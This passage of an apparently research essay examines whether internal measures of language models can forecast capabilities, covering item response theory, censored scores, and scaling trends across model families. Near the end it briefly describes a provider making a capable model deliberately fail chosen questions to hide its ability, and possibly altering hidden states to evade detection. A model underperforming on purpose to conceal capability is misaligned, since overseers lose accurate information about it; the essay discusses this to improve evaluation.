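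But a shortage of layers is a poor explanation for the flat second step in Llama-2. The 70-billion-parameter model has 80 layers and the 7-billion one has 32, so the larger model should have done better. The explanation could still hold if larger models spread the same two steps over proportionally more layers.

Depth doesn't explain several other failures either. Guo and colleagues' three-layer transformer mastered two-step problems, while Allen-Zhu's smallest models, with 24 layers, did no better than guessing. The difference probably came from training. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), models failed to combine two invented facts learned in fine-tuning, but could combine one invented fact with one they already knew. The number of steps and layers was the same in both cases.

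The steps may not always happen in order, either. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) decoded hidden states from two models as they answered questions of up to four steps. On four-step questions in Llama 3 8B, the final answer became readable at layer 4.2 on average, before the first intermediate answer at layer 5.6. They saw no reversal on two-step questions, so the model may still run short of layers there.

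Researchers could test whether a shortage of layers causes the plateau by training models with equal parameter counts but different depths. If it does, deeper models should rise above the plateau and wider ones should not. Running the same layers twice should also help, without adding parameters. The plateau would then be a limit of one architecture at a given depth, and researchers could not rely on it to forecast results for models with a different design.

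## From internal measures to forecasts

A nearly flat curve can still support a forecast of growth if the forecaster extrapolates ability instead of the score. Suppose three models, each ten times as large as the last, get 88, 95 and 98 per cent of a set of easy items right (b = −1, with a = 1 and no guessing). On a plot, the curve seems about to level off. Under the Rasch model, the scores correspond to abilities of 1, 2 and 3. If ability keeps rising by 1 with each tenfold increase in size, it reaches 5 after two more increases. A model with that ability would get 88 per cent of much harder items (b = 3) right, compared with 50 per cent for the largest model tested. On the easy items, it would score less than two points higher than the largest model tested.

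Converting scores to abilities doesn't add precision. With 100 items per model, the 90 per cent interval for the forecast ability runs from 2.9 to 7.1, or between 47 and 98 per cent of the harder items answered correctly. With 1,000 items per model, the range narrows to between 79 and 94 per cent. Both ranges assume that the line stays straight.

What a forecaster can say depends on why the curve is flat:

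| Reason for the flat curve | Forecast it supports |
|---|---|
| Task ceiling | Ability is above some level. Its growth is unknown. |
| Task floor | Ability is below some level. Scores may rise steeply in larger models. |
| Limit set by the input or noise | The score will stay flat on these data, whatever happens to ability. |
| Scores not comparable | None, until the models are on a common scale. |
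| Too little data | A range of growth rates, including the upper end of the interval. |
| Capability limit | Little or no growth in somewhat larger models of the same kind. |

Researchers who forecast behaviour have begun to extrapolate ability in this way. They use models' answers rather than hidden states, but forecasts from internal measures would have the same problems.

### Predicting hard items from easy ones

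Truong, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Scaling Laws*, model ability as a straight line in the logarithm of training compute C:

θ = α + β log C

They then average the two-parameter formula over the items to get the expected score.

Truong and colleagues used 6,612 checkpoints of small language models, with 4 million to 1 billion parameters, trained on 25 different mixtures of text. They calibrated 37,682 questions from ten multiple-choice benchmarks on the models trained on five of the mixtures. For models trained on the other 20, they estimated ability from only 50 questions per benchmark, using the probability each model assigned to the right answer.

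The usual method predicts a model's loss from compute and then its score from the loss, which takes seven parameters per benchmark. Two of them set the scores at which the curve starts and ends. If all the small models score near chance, their results contain little information about the upper end.

The main test was whether smaller models could predict which of two text mixtures would produce the better model at 1 billion parameters. The item response method did as well as the best conventional method on three benchmarks and better on four. It found no useful trend on BoolQ, HellaSwag and WinoGrande, which Truong and colleagues attribute to a lack of variety in the questions. Question difficulties on BoolQ, for example, had a standard deviation of 0.19, compared with 0.55 on ARC Challenge, a science test. But similar difficulties alone would not cause the problem, because questions that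 all match the models' ability are highly informative. The questions probably also discriminate poorly between stronger and weaker models, which would explain why they provide little information at every level of ability.

Another of their experiments is close to what a forecaster needs when scores on an easy test have levelled off. The researchers split each benchmark into an easy and a hard part, estimated the models' ability from the easy part, and predicted the scaling curve on the hard part without using the models' answers to the hard questions. In the examples they show, the predicted curves follow the real ones closely, but the paper gives the average errors only as plots. The method also worked when they used ARC Easy to predict the curve on ARC Challenge, though the models' estimated abilities on these two tests correlate at 0.99.

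The researchers needed to know how difficult the hard questions were to make these predictions, and they had estimated this from other models of the same sizes. A researcher whose largest model has reached a ceiling has no stronger models to use for estimating the difficulty of harder questions. Truong and colleagues acknowledge that their method is limited to benchmarks that earlier models have answered.

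Their simulations suggest that studies of internal measures might need only a few models. When the responses were probabilities, two models were enough to recover the item difficulties in a one-parameter fit, whereas right-or-wrong responses required at least 64. But the simulated probabilities differed from the true ones by only about 0.01, and a probe's probabilities are likely to be much noisier.

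### Joining benchmarks into a longer trend

Because benchmarks saturate within a few years, a model from 2023 and one from 2026 may have no informative benchmark in common. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), a study by the research group Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, treats each benchmark as a single item and applies the two-parameter formula to its average score. The slope a is small if the benchmark mixes very easy and very hard questions. The researchers fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, including only models with results on at least four. Models tested on both an easier and a harder benchmark make it possible to place the two on one difficulty scale.

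In cross-validation, the mean squared error on scores left out of the fit was 0.0098, so a typical prediction was off by about 10 percentage points. A straight line cut off at 0 and 1 predicted the scores equally well. The data therefore don't show how scores bend near those bounds, and the estimated ability of a model close to a ceiling depends on that shape.

The estimated abilities also predict an outside measure, the length of software tasks that models can complete. They account for 85 per cent of the variance in the logarithm of that length. The 18 individual benchmarks with enough data to compare accounted for a median of 62 per cent.

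The ability of the best models rose by 0.55 units a year (95 per cent interval 0.45 to 0.67), about the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. To test the extrapolation, Ho and colleagues fitted a line to the models available at the start of September 2024 and compared its forecast with the following year's models. The forecast was slightly too low, probably because of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The test was hard because they had deliberately chosen a date just before these models appeared.

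A fit that allows one change of slope puts the change in April 2024, when growth rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. But on simulated data with no change in growth, the same procedure still detected one 38 per cent of the time on average. If a change of slope is this hard to detect with 179 models, a study of internal measures in a dozen models is unlikely to identify the size at which growth stops.

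The study's newest benchmarks have a floor problem. Most models score close to zero on them, which shows that they are hard but not how hard, and Ho and colleagues suspect that their estimated difficulties are too high. The formula also assumes that scores run from 0 to 1. In practice, guessing raises the lowest score, and errors in the answer key lower the highest. For a probe, this simplification would be too crude, so a forecaster would have to build in the surface baseline and the headroom:

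score = baseline + headroom / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Without this change, a probe that levels off at its attainable maximum would seem to show an ability that has stopped growing.

### An ability curve that still bends

Estimated ability can also level off. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* measures ability on 18 scales, such as logical reasoning and knowledge of natural sciences. Rubrics define how demanding an item is on each scale, from level 0 to level 5 and above. GPT-4o applied the rubrics to 16,108 items from 20 benchmarks. A model's ability on a scale is roughly the level at which it gets half the items right, counting only items that are no more demanding on any other scale.

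Because the levels come from an item's content, a researcher can place a new item on the scales before any model has answered it. This could help with the shortage of calibrated hard items if the rated level predicts whether models answer the item correctly.

To test that, the researchers trained a classifier for each of 15 models to predict from an item's ratings whether the model would get it right. They compared it with a language model fine-tuned on the text of the items. The scores are averages that give more weight to the more accurate models:

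| Items in the test | AUROC from ratings | AUROC from text | Calibration error from ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same tasks as in training | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.01 |
| New tasks | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.02 |
| New benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.04 |

The ratings carry over to new material better than the text does. But the test involves predicting how a known model will do on new items, while a scaling forecast has to predict how a new model will do.

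The study also plots ability against size for Llama 3 models with 1 to 405 billion parameters and for Qwen models with 1.5 to 32 billion, trained on output from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. In both families, the step from the second-largest to the largest model brought a smaller gain on nearly all 18 scales. The study calls this a clear diminishing return and contrasts its scales with accuracy, which can't exceed 100 per cent.

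The scales have no upper limit, but few items are at level 5 or above. According to the supplement to the 2026 version of *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, each fit also assumes that success falls to zero at level 20, and this assumed point has as much weight as all the real data together. The estimated ability of a model that still does well at level 5 may therefore depend heavily on this assumption.

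A ceiling is a less likely explanation for the bend in Llama's curve. On knowledge of natural sciences, the largest model has an ability of 4.3 and gets fewer than 40 per cent of the level-5 items right, so the items are hard enough for it. Across all items, the models with 11, 90 and 405 billion parameters got 46, 65 and 68 per cent right, so even the largest was far from a perfect score. In log-odds, accuracy rose by 0.82 per tenfold increase in size between the first two models and by 0.26 between the last two. With 16,108 items, sampling noise can't account for the difference.

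However, the models may differ in more than size, because the largest is from Llama 3.1 and the others are from Llama 3.2. Each family also has only one step at the top of its size range. The result is good evidence that growth slowed between these particular models, but it doesn't establish a capability limit, because ability was still rising and the comparison doesn't isolate size.

### Scores that give only a bound

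Ward and colleagues (2026) estimated how long a task models can do without written reasoning. This is one of the behavioural measures closest to an internal one, since the models have to work out the answer in their hidden states. The estimate has problems with both the weakest and the strongest models. GPT-2 and GPT-3 fall at or below the shortest task length that the tests can measure, so the researchers left them out of the trend. GPT-5.5's estimate is three minutes, but the interval runs from 0.8 to 62 minutes, partly because the model is almost always right on the easiest tasks.

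That interval covers about six doublings, or more than six years of progress at the estimated rate of roughly one doubling a year. It extends about 20-fold upwards but only about 4-fold downwards, as one would expect when the tasks have become too easy to measure the model's ability.

Statisticians call a value censored when the data show only that it lies above or below some limit. A perfect score is an example. Suppose a model gets 100 out of 100 items right, all with b = −1 and a = 1. The lowest success rate that would produce this result at least 5 per cent of the time satisfies

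P¹⁰⁰ = 0.05

which gives P = 0.970. The corresponding ability is

θ = −1 + log(0.970 / 0.030) ≈ 2.5

With 95 per cent confidence, then, the model's ability is at least 2.5. The score sets no upper limit.

Treating such scores as exact flattens a fitted trend. Suppose seven successive models have abilities of 1 through 7, and each answers these 100 items. A common fix for a perfect score is to count half an error, which turns 100 right answers into 99.5 and gives an estimated ability of 4.3.

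| True ability | Right answers | Treated as exact | Treated as censored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 95 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| 3 | 98 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| 4, 5, 6 and 7 | 100 each | 4.3 each | at least 2.5 each |

A line through the "exact" abilities rises by 0.57 units per step instead of 1. It predicts an ability of 6.1 two steps beyond the largest model, where the true value is 9. The last four points, viewed alone, look like a plateau.

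A better method is to fit the trend to the right and wrong answers, without first estimating each model's ability. A perfect score then counts only against trends that place the model too low. In this example, the estimated slope is about 1.2 with a standard error of 0.3, which is compatible with the true value of 1.

Nearly all the information in that fit comes from the three smallest models, and the rest comes from assuming a straight line. If the four largest models all had the same ability, their 400 right answers would show only that it was above about 3.9. The researcher therefore needs harder items to distinguish growth up to 7 from a plateau at 4.

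A score at the floor gives an upper bound on a model's ability. Leaving out models at the floor avoids treating their scores as exact, but it can also flatten a trend. Weak models that happen to score above the floor stay in, which makes early ability look higher than it was. Including the other models' scores as upper bounds would reduce this bias.

For an internal measure, the censoring point is the highest attainable score, which may be well below 1. If noise or missing information caps a probe's score at 0.82, a score of 0.82 gives only a lower bound on the model's ability. When the maximum is unknown, the forecaster can't tell which scores are censored and should repeat the fit with several plausible values for the maximum.

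### From small open models to frontier models

All these methods assume that results at the model sizes studied can help predict results for later models. Truong and colleagues' straight lines, for instance, end at 1 billion parameters.

Growth rates differ even between generations of one model family. Ho and colleagues estimated that a tenfold increase in training compute added about 0.41 units of ability in the first generation of Llama, 0.46 in the second and 0.28 in Llama 3.1. They distrust the Llama 3.1 figure but found no strong reason to exclude it. With only four models in each generation, some of the variation may be noise, but a forecaster with data from only one generation would not see the variation.

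A curve of ability against size within one family also leaves out improvements in training. Ho and colleagues estimate that better methods would raise ability by about 0.3 units a year even if compute stayed the same, roughly half of the total growth at the frontier. The estimate is uncertain, with a range of 0.1 to 0.5, but even the lower figure would add up over several years.

The models in *General Scales* show how large the effect of training can be. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen model got 75 per cent of the items right, more than the 405-billion-parameter Llama model, and OpenAI's reasoning model o1 got 84 per cent. Qwen and o1 both write out long reasoning before they answer. Someone who extrapolated the bend in the Llama curve might have predicted slow progress just as a different training method was producing much better results.

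Forecasting from internal measures carries a further risk, because a larger model may do the same task by a different mechanism. In Ma and Rui's rhyming experiment, Gemma-3-27B relied on information at the line break, while Llama-3-70B rhymed well without it. A flat score at the line break is little help in predicting future rhyming ability if the next model represents the rhyme elsewhere. The evaluation-awareness power law also did not hold within the model families Manek tested.

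Only the developers of closed models such as Claude and GPT can read those models' hidden states. Outside researchers have to extrapolate from trends in open models, and usually can't check whether those trends hold in the closed ones.

Researchers can at least test their method on open models. They can fit the trend on smaller models and predict the result for the largest, then leave out one family at a time and predict its results from the others. A harder test is to predict results for models trained in a new way, as in the September 2024 comparison. For each test, they should report how often the prediction intervals contained the result and whether the forecast beat the assumption that nothing would change. If a method fails on a held-out model of 30 billion parameters, there is little reason to trust it for a frontier model.

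### Are internal measures worth forecasting from?

The best argument for internal measures is that they may still be informative when a model gets every item wrong, because its hidden states may contain part of the computation. This was the case in the training checkpoints from which probes recovered outputs that the models could not yet produce. Hanna and Ameisen likewise found planning features in Qwen-3 models that did not yet write "an" reliably.

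But those features were rarely active in the two smallest Qwen-3 models. A forecaster with only those two models would have seen a floor in both the behaviour and the internal measure.

Another argument for internal measures is that a model's behaviour can be deliberately misleading. *General Scales* warns that a provider could use the public rubrics to decide which questions a capable model should fail, giving it a believable profile of weaknesses. Hidden states might still reveal the concealed ability. However, the provider could also train the model in ways that change its hidden states, so this advantage is unproven.

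The case against internal measures is mostly practical. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 existing scores from 179 models to work with, whereas a typical study of internal measures covers few models and has no calibrated items. A probe may also find information that the model doesn't use. And since forecasts usually concern what models will do, a forecast from an internal measure must also link that measure to behaviour, and the link may be different in larger models.

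For now, behaviour is the better basis for most forecasts. Internal measures are most promising as a supplement when a model's answers score at the floor but measures of its hidden states do not. A researcher could test whether they help by using the Qwen-3 models with up to 8 billion parameters to forecast how often the 14-billion-parameter model writes "an" correctly, first from success rates alone and then with the activity of the planning features added. If the features made the forecast more accurate, and did the same for other tasks and model families, forecasters would have good reason to use them.
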